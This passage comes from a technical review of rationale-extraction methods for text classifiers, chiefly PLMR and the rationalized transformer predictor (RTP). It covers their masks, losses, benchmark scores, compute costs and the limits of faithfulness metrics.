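|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| CR, recomputed from its precision and recall | 41.3 | 51.9 | 40.7 |
| PLMR without the full-text and matching losses | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

PLMR's F1 scores are 12 to 18 points higher than CR's, but part of this lead seems to come from a difference in averaging. PLMR's F1 scores equal the harmonic means of its printed precision and recall, while CR's are 2 to 3 points below the harmonic means of its own. This happens when F1 is computed for each review and then averaged. On the same basis, PLMR's lead is still large, at 9 to 16 points.

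Yuan and colleagues also removed the full-text and matching losses. This lowered the score by 1.8 points for appearance, 4.5 for aroma and 3.1 for palate, so most of the lead over CR remains without them. If the published version used h(x) = x with gradients through both losses, this ablation would only halve the weight of the task loss relative to the penalties on the mask, and would not test the effect of the full text.

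The layer from which PLMR selects and the gradual pruning appear to matter more. With a single pruning layer and about 20% of the text selected, average F1 for aroma over five seeds was highest when seven of BERT's 12 layers belonged to the selector. According to Yuan and colleagues, a selector with fewer layers represents the text less well and leaves a large predictor that overfits to bad rationales, while one with more layers produces token vectors that are too similar. Two pruning layers did much better than one, and BERT-large, which has 24 layers, needed three.

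PLMR also works with other encoders. On the appearance aspect at about 20% sparsity, F1 was between 87.5 and 89.3 for the base and large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. This is good evidence that PLMR doesn't depend on one lucky combination of encoder and settings, at least on the easiest of the three aspects.

On full-length reviews, PLMR had a higher F1 than the GRU systems on all three aspects at 10% and 20% sparsity. At 30%, the GRU version of MCD was slightly ahead for appearance (73.4 against 72.9). On the service aspect of HotelReview, PLMR was slightly ahead of MCD (49.2 against 47.8).

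The comparison with BERT systems leaves out DR and the BERT version of MCD, which scored 85.0 and 87.1 for appearance in 2023. Those scores come from decorrelated reviews and from selections of nearly a fifth of the text, so they can't be compared directly with PLMR's 56.8. PLMR's 89.0 at 19.5% sparsity is more comparable, but it comes from the original, correlated reviews, which should be harder. It is unclear whether PLMR selects better than a plain RNP with a slow predictor. A practitioner should try the slow predictor first because it takes only a few lines of code.

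### Whether unselected words reach PLMR's predictor

Yuan and colleagues state that at test time the predictor uses only the rationale, which makes the explanation faithful. Their equations are ambiguous about what the predictor receives. The mask multiplies the input text in the formula for the rationale loss, but it multiplies hidden states in the description of the pruning layers, and the predictor also receives hidden states in the formula for the full-text loss.

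The predictor consists of layers 8 to 12, so it presumably receives the surviving vectors from layer 7. If so, there is leakage, because these vectors come from layers that processed the whole review.

The other reading is that the embeddings of the selected words go directly into layer 8. This would prevent leakage, but in pre-training layer 8 only received the output of layer 7, so it would have to learn to handle a different kind of input.

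A developer can find out which reading is correct by checking the public code to see which tensor enters layer 8 when the model predicts from the rationale. The direct test for leakage, with both pruning masks held fixed, would also show which is correct.

Leakage wouldn't invalidate the F1 scores, which only compare the selected words with the human-marked ones. It would mean PLMR finds the right passages but doesn't guarantee that its label depends on them alone. The high F1 is not evidence against leakage. The vectors of words in the sentence about aroma probably contain more information about aroma than other vectors do, so a selector might still choose those words even if every vector leaked some information.

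A developer who needs the guarantee could send the selected words through all 12 layers again, with attention to all unselected positions blocked, and predict the label from that pass. During training, each review would then go through seven layers for the selection, 12 for the rationale and five for the full-text loss. That makes 24 layers instead of 17, the same as two complete BERTs, and the published scores might not hold for this version.

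### What PLMR's scores mean for tuning depth

PLMR shows that joint training with every Transformer layer tuned can produce good rationales, but it doesn't show that tuning every layer is the reason. Yuan and colleagues trained all of PLMR's layers in every experiment, and PLMR differs from RNP and CR in the layer that selects the words, the pruning, the losses, the use of one shared encoder and probably the learning rates.

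A fairer comparison with full tuning would tune the top two layers of each part of PLMR, layers 6 and 7 for selection and layers 11 and 12 for prediction, and freeze the other eight. Tuning only the top two layers of the whole BERT would leave the selector with no trainable Transformer layers, because both belong to the predictor. If both versions used the same losses and seeds, and each had its own learning-rate search, the difference in F1 would measure the effect of tuning the other eight layers.

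## Training the classifier on the full text and the selection in the same model

Most procedures for stabilizing joint training limit how far the predictor can adapt to a poor selection. The rationalized transformer predictor (RTP) of Brinner and Zarrieß prevents this adaptation by training its classifier only on full texts. A single BERT model classifies the text and, in the same pass, scores every word as evidence for each class. Interlocking can't arise in its usual form because no predictor learns from the selected words.

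The design simplifies the three-player game from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), in which the selector is trained to pick words that help the predictor and to leave nothing useful for a second predictor that reads the unselected words. In RTP, the selector and both predictors share one set of weights.

### One training step

For a text x whose true class is c, a training step works as follows:

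1. BERT reads the unaltered text. The final vector of its start marker gives the class probabilities, and each word's final vector gives the numbers from which RTP computes a separate mask for every class. Mask values lie between 0 and 1.

2. The mask for class c produces two altered texts. In one, words with low mask values fade into an uninformative background b. In the other, words with high values do.

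3. The same BERT classifies both altered texts, with its weights treated as constants.

4. The error travels back through these two passes to the mask, and from the mask into the first pass, where it updates the weights.

The fading is a blend of embeddings, with m as the mask for class c:

$$x^c=m\,x+(1-m)\,b,\qquad \bar x^c=(1-m)\,x+m\,b$$

Because the blend is continuous, training needs no sampling and no gradient estimator.

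Holding the weights constant in step 3 prevents the classifier from learning from the altered texts. Otherwise, it might learn to predict "positive" whenever most of a text has faded, even if the mask hasn't selected the right words. UNIREX protects less against this because Chan and colleagues' faithfulness loss does update the predictor.

In PyTorch, `torch.autograd.grad(loss, mask)` returns the gradient for the mask without storing gradients for the weights. The program can then backpropagate this gradient through the first pass together with the classification loss.

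However, an update that improves the mask also changes the classifier slightly, because both use the same Transformer layers in the first pass.

### The smooth mask

People usually mark phrases or sentences, while a selector that scores each word separately tends to pick scattered words. RTP therefore lets neighboring words influence each other. For each class, the model outputs two numbers per word: a weight w, which says how strongly the word should be in or out, and a reach σ, which says how far this influence extends. The mask value of word j is

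$$m_j=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

With σ = 3, a word passes 72% of its weight to each adjacent word, 26% to each word two places away and 5% to each word three places away.

Take the three-word review "watched, really funny" and the mask for "positive", with invented outputs:

| | watched | really | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | −3 | −0.5 | 4 |
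| Reach σ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of "watched" | −3.00 | −1.10 | −0.05 |
| Influence of "really" | −0.36 | −0.50 | −0.36 |
| Influence of "funny" | 1.05 | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| Sum before rounding | −2.30 | 1.26 | 3.59 |
| Mask value | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mask value without neighbors | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

The mask would mostly remove "really" if it appeared alone, but keeps it next to "funny", so the two words form a phrase. The negative weight of "watched" has too short a range to disrupt that phrase, so the mask can still change sharply at the phrase's boundary.

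The formula comes from MaRC, a method that *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) applies to already trained classifiers. MaRC optimizes w and σ from scratch for each text instead of using a network to predict the mask. This can take two to three minutes per text with BERT-base. Removing the penalty that favors a long reach lowered MaRC's span score on movie reviews from 0.163 to 0.091, but its token F1 only from 0.473 to 0.447. The span score counts a human-marked span as found if its overlap with a predicted span covers more than half of the two spans' combined extent. So the smoothing mainly helps to recover whole phrases.

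### The losses

RTP trains the mask with two losses. The first is the cross-entropy on the kept text, which is low if the kept words are enough to predict the label. The second applies to the complement:

$$L^{\bar c}=\max\big(0,\;M(\bar x^c)[c]-\alpha\big)$$

Here M(x̄ᶜ)[c] is the probability of class c given the complement, and α is a threshold below which the loss is zero. This loss pushes all the evidence for the class into the rationale, whereas a few strongly predictive words would be enough to make the first loss low.

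The last two terms of the objective are penalties. One grows with the average mask value and its square, so each additional word increases the penalty more as the mask gets longer. The other pulls every σ toward 3. Brinner and Zarrieß multiply the ordinary classification loss by 2, each mask loss by 5 and each penalty by 3.

Suppose that in the example the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.90 on the kept text and 0.30 on the complement, and that α is 0.2. The weighted losses are then:

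| Part of the objective | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the full text | 2 × 0.051 | 0.10 |
| Kept text | 5 × 0.105 | 0.53 |
| Complement | 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) | 0.50 |
| Length of the mask | 3 × 0.076 | 0.23 |
| Reach | 3 × 0.027 | 0.08 |

The mask for "negative" adds only its own penalties, because the two mask losses apply only to true classes.

RTP has no target sparsity, so the balance between these terms determines how much text stays visible. A user who wants exactly 10% of the words has to take the highest-scoring ones afterwards.

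### Unfamiliar inputs in the scoring passes

A classifier trained only on full texts has never processed a text in which most words are masked. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare a model for such inputs, and that the model may even forget what it learned about mask tokens in pre-training. The mask could therefore select words that happen to produce the right output when most others are masked, even though they had little influence on the classifier's decision on the full text.

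Brinner and Zarrieß use the padding token as the background, reasoning that a model learns to treat it as uninformative because padding appears regardless of content. But if an attention mask hides the padding, as it normally does, the model learns nothing about the padding vectors during fine-tuning.

They expect training on many texts to reduce the problem, because accidental triggers differ from text to text while real evidence recurs. RTP agrees better with human rationales than MaRC does, which fits this explanation. Madsen and colleagues address the problem more directly by hiding a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch. Because the hiding is random, as in EVAL-X, adding it to RTP shouldn't bring back interlocking.

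In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a masking network against a frozen classifier of DNA sequences. With soft masks, the classifier's balanced accuracy on four broad groups of organisms was 98.4%, almost the same as on complete sequences. It fell to 76.4% when the same masks were rounded to 0 and 1. Their method shrinks embeddings, while RTP blends them, but anyone who shows users a hard selection from RTP should still test that selection separately.

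### Accuracy and agreement with human rationales

Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP on Movies and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology. The INAS task is to decide which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses, and some papers address several. All systems use BERT-base for Movies and PubMedBERT for INAS.

The table reports agreement as the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric ranks all words by score and averages precision over every possible cutoff, so it doesn't depend on a chosen sparsity. L2E-MaRC is a network trained to reproduce the rationales that MaRC finds for an ordinary classifier.

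| System | Movies, classification F1 | Movies, agreement | INAS, classification F1 | INAS, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.316 | – | 0.220 |
| Two-player (Lei and colleagues) | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.287 |
| CAR | – | 0.384 | – | 0.314 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.474 | 0.654 | 0.268 |
| A2R with noise | 0.950 | 0.483 | 0.618 | 0.258 |
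| L2E-MaRC | 0.965 | 0.565 | 0.776 | 0.431 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.777 | 0.445 |

RTP classifies about as well as an ordinary BERT, which scores 0.965 on Movies and 0.776 on INAS. The Movies test set has about 200 reviews, so the difference of 0.01 is about two reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. The three-player system and both versions of A2R lose more on INAS than on Movies, up to 0.16 for A2R with noise. Scientific abstracts may give a predictor too little information once most of the words are removed, but this doesn't explain the two-player system, which loses 0.035 on Movies and only 0.023 on INAS.

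On INAS, most rival systems are barely better than random scores at finding the marked words. They produce one mask per text, which can't show which words support which hypothesis. This is at most part of the explanation, because CAR also produces a rationale for each class and reaches only 0.314. On Movies, where one mask is enough, RTP's lead over the two-player system shrinks to 0.05.

L2E-MaRC almost matches RTP on both datasets. It keeps an ordinary classifier and trains the selector separately, so the good agreement doesn't come from putting both in one model. Both methods use a classifier trained on full texts, the smooth mask, and a network that learns from many examples. RTP recovers whole spans better and needs much less preparation, because L2E-MaRC requires running MaRC on the training texts first. At two to three minutes per text, that would take 53 to 80 hours for the 1,600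 Movies training reviews.

These agreement scores depend partly on human annotations, which Brinner and Zarrieß used to choose the checkpoint. After each epoch, they measured the model's classification performance and its agreement with marked rationales on validation texts, and they chose the checkpoint by a combination of the two. The annotations weren't used in the training loss, but a project without any couldn't choose its checkpoint this way and might get worse rationales. The procedure appears to have been the same for the other systems, so it affects the scores more than the ranking. It may even have helped the other systems by skipping epochs in which their rationales had collapsed.

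### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

RTP's lead is largest on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. To measure it, Brinner and Zarrieß remove the top 5% of words, then the top 10%, and so on up to 95%, and average the drop in the probability of the correct class. For sufficiency, where lower is better, they keep those words and remove the rest. Shapley value sampling, included for comparison, adds words to a text in random order and records how each one changes the output of an already trained classifier.

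| System | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | INAS, comprehensiveness | INAS, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 0.210 | −0.024 | 0.367 | −0.052 |
| Three-player | 0.354 | 0.003 | 0.472 | 0.017 |
| A2R | 0.320 | 0.109 | 0.338 | 0.128 |
| A2R with noise | 0.338 | 0.005 | 0.408 | 0.211 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.827 | −0.029 | 0.587 | −0.012 |
| RTP | 0.851 | −0.029 | 0.697 | 0.088 |

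RTP's score of 0.851 on Movies means that the correct label had an average probability of at most 0.149 after the removals, since a probability can't exceed 1. With two equally common labels, a text without evidence should leave that probability near 0.5, so the remaining words must have favored the opposite label. RTP's mask for "positive" ranks negative words last, so removing the top words leaves a negative text. A selector with a single mask picks up evidence for both labels and would score only about 0.5 even if it found all of it. Part of RTP's lead on Movies thus reflects its separate masks rather than greater faithfulness. RTP also leads on INAS, where this limit matters much less because an uninformative text leaves each of the ten classes with a low probability.

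RTP does worse than the two- and three-player systems on INAS sufficiency. The predictors in those systems were trained on selected words rather than full texts, so fragments resemble their training data. Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency mainly captures the influence of the surrounding context, so these scores are weak evidence of which system chose better words.

Each trained extractor in the table has its own classifier, and masking scores vary between classifiers for reasons unrelated to their explanations. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) compared a BERT and a RoBERTa that detect toxic comments almost equally well. Masking the most important words one by one left the label unchanged throughout for 9% of texts with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. A fairer test of RTP's masks would apply Shapley value sampling to RTP's own classifier.

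A model can also raise its comprehensiveness score by responding differently to altered texts. In an experiment in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, adding a detector for such texts to a movie-review classifier raised the score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation. RTP keeps its weights constant in the scoring passes, which prevents the direct form of this trick. But it trains its masks on quantities closely related to the two in the table, so good scores partly reflect the training objective.

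### Compute and memory

If a forward pass through one BERT is one unit of compute, RTP's first pass takes 3 units per text, like any full fine-tuning. Each altered text adds 2 units, one for the forward pass and one for carrying gradients back to the mask. Each true class requires two altered texts, so a text with one true class takes 7 units and an INAS abstract that addresses two hypotheses takes 11. By comparison, two fully tuned models take 6 units, and a three-player system with three fully tuned models takes 9.

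These figures are per epoch, and RTP needs more epochs than an ordinary classifier because the masks converge more slowly than the classification does. Brinner and Zarrieß don't say how many more.

RTP stores one set of weights instead of two, which saves about 1.75 GB of memory for the weights and optimizer. Keeping the activations of three passes at once can use up that saving, because the third pass adds 3.5 to 5.6 GB for 16 texts of 512 tokens. Processing the two altered texts one after the other avoids this, since only the gradient for the mask has to be kept from each.

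At test time, RTP produces the label and the rationale in one pass. A separate selector and predictor need two passes, while MaRC and Shapley value sampling need hundreds.

### What the rationale guarantees

In an ordinary extractor, the predictor receives only the selected words, so it can't use any others. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this "certification of exclusion", and Jain and colleagues base FRESH's claim to faithfulness on it. RTP lacks this guarantee because its classifier reads the full text, so a word outside the rationale may have influenced the label.

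Brinner and Zarrieß nevertheless consider RTP more faithful, because its rationale explains a decision instead of determining it. Their argument builds on *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which describes a system that labels a review of a film about Iran as negative. The selector might choose that label because of the word "Iran", which it has learned to associate with bad reviews, and then pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The system's design guarantees that "Iran" did not reach the predictor, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the label.

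Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether masks reveal the label. A network that received only the mask, with no words, predicted the output of Lei and colleagues' method on IMDB with 69% accuracy, where chance is 50%. For FRESH, the accuracy was 54%. The exclusion guarantee therefore holds, but only for the predictor, because the selector still reads the whole text.

The case for hiding unselected words from the predictor is strongest when someone disputes a decision. If a patient suspects that the name of a hospital affected a diagnosis, and an extractor left the name out, an auditor can at least prove that the predictor never received it, and can then examine the selector separately. With RTP, the auditor can show only that the name has a low score. RTP's training makes important words less likely to score low, but doesn't rule this out for any particular text.

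Brinner and Zarrieß write that RTP "completely bypasses" interlocking and the problem of selectors that dictate the label. That is fair as far as the classifier is concerned, since the mask can't change a decision made in the same pass. But the mask is itself a prediction that can be wrong, so it may not show the true reasons for the decision.

The mask shown to the user is most likely to be wrong when the predicted label is wrong. RTP trains the mask for a class only on texts that belong to that class, and on all other texts it pushes the mask toward being empty. When the classifier mistakes a negative review for a positive one, the user sees the "positive" mask, which has learned to select little from negative reviews. The faithfulness scores don't reveal this problem because they are based on the probability of the correct class, even when the model predicted another.

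Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that predicts from the full text, selects a highlight, and then verifies that the highlight alone leads to the same label. RTP trains toward this result but doesn't check it for each text. A developer can add the check with one more forward pass on the hard selection, and can test the remaining text with another. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), which selects regions of pathology slides for a frozen classifier, sets a threshold for each test. The probability of the class must be at or above one threshold when the classifier sees only the selected regions, and at or below the other when it sees only the rest. A rationale that passes both tests is sufficient for the label, and the remaining text isn't. Even so, the original decision may have depended on combinations of words that neither test examines.

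None of this ensures that people will find the rationales convincing. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied MaRC, which shares RTP's mask and blending, to a classifier of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The rationales scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts would give. The experts evaluated rationales for only ten cases, and the mismatch may come from the classifier rather than from MaRC. A model can predict violations from facts that a lawyer would consider irrelevant, and a faithful rationale should include those facts.
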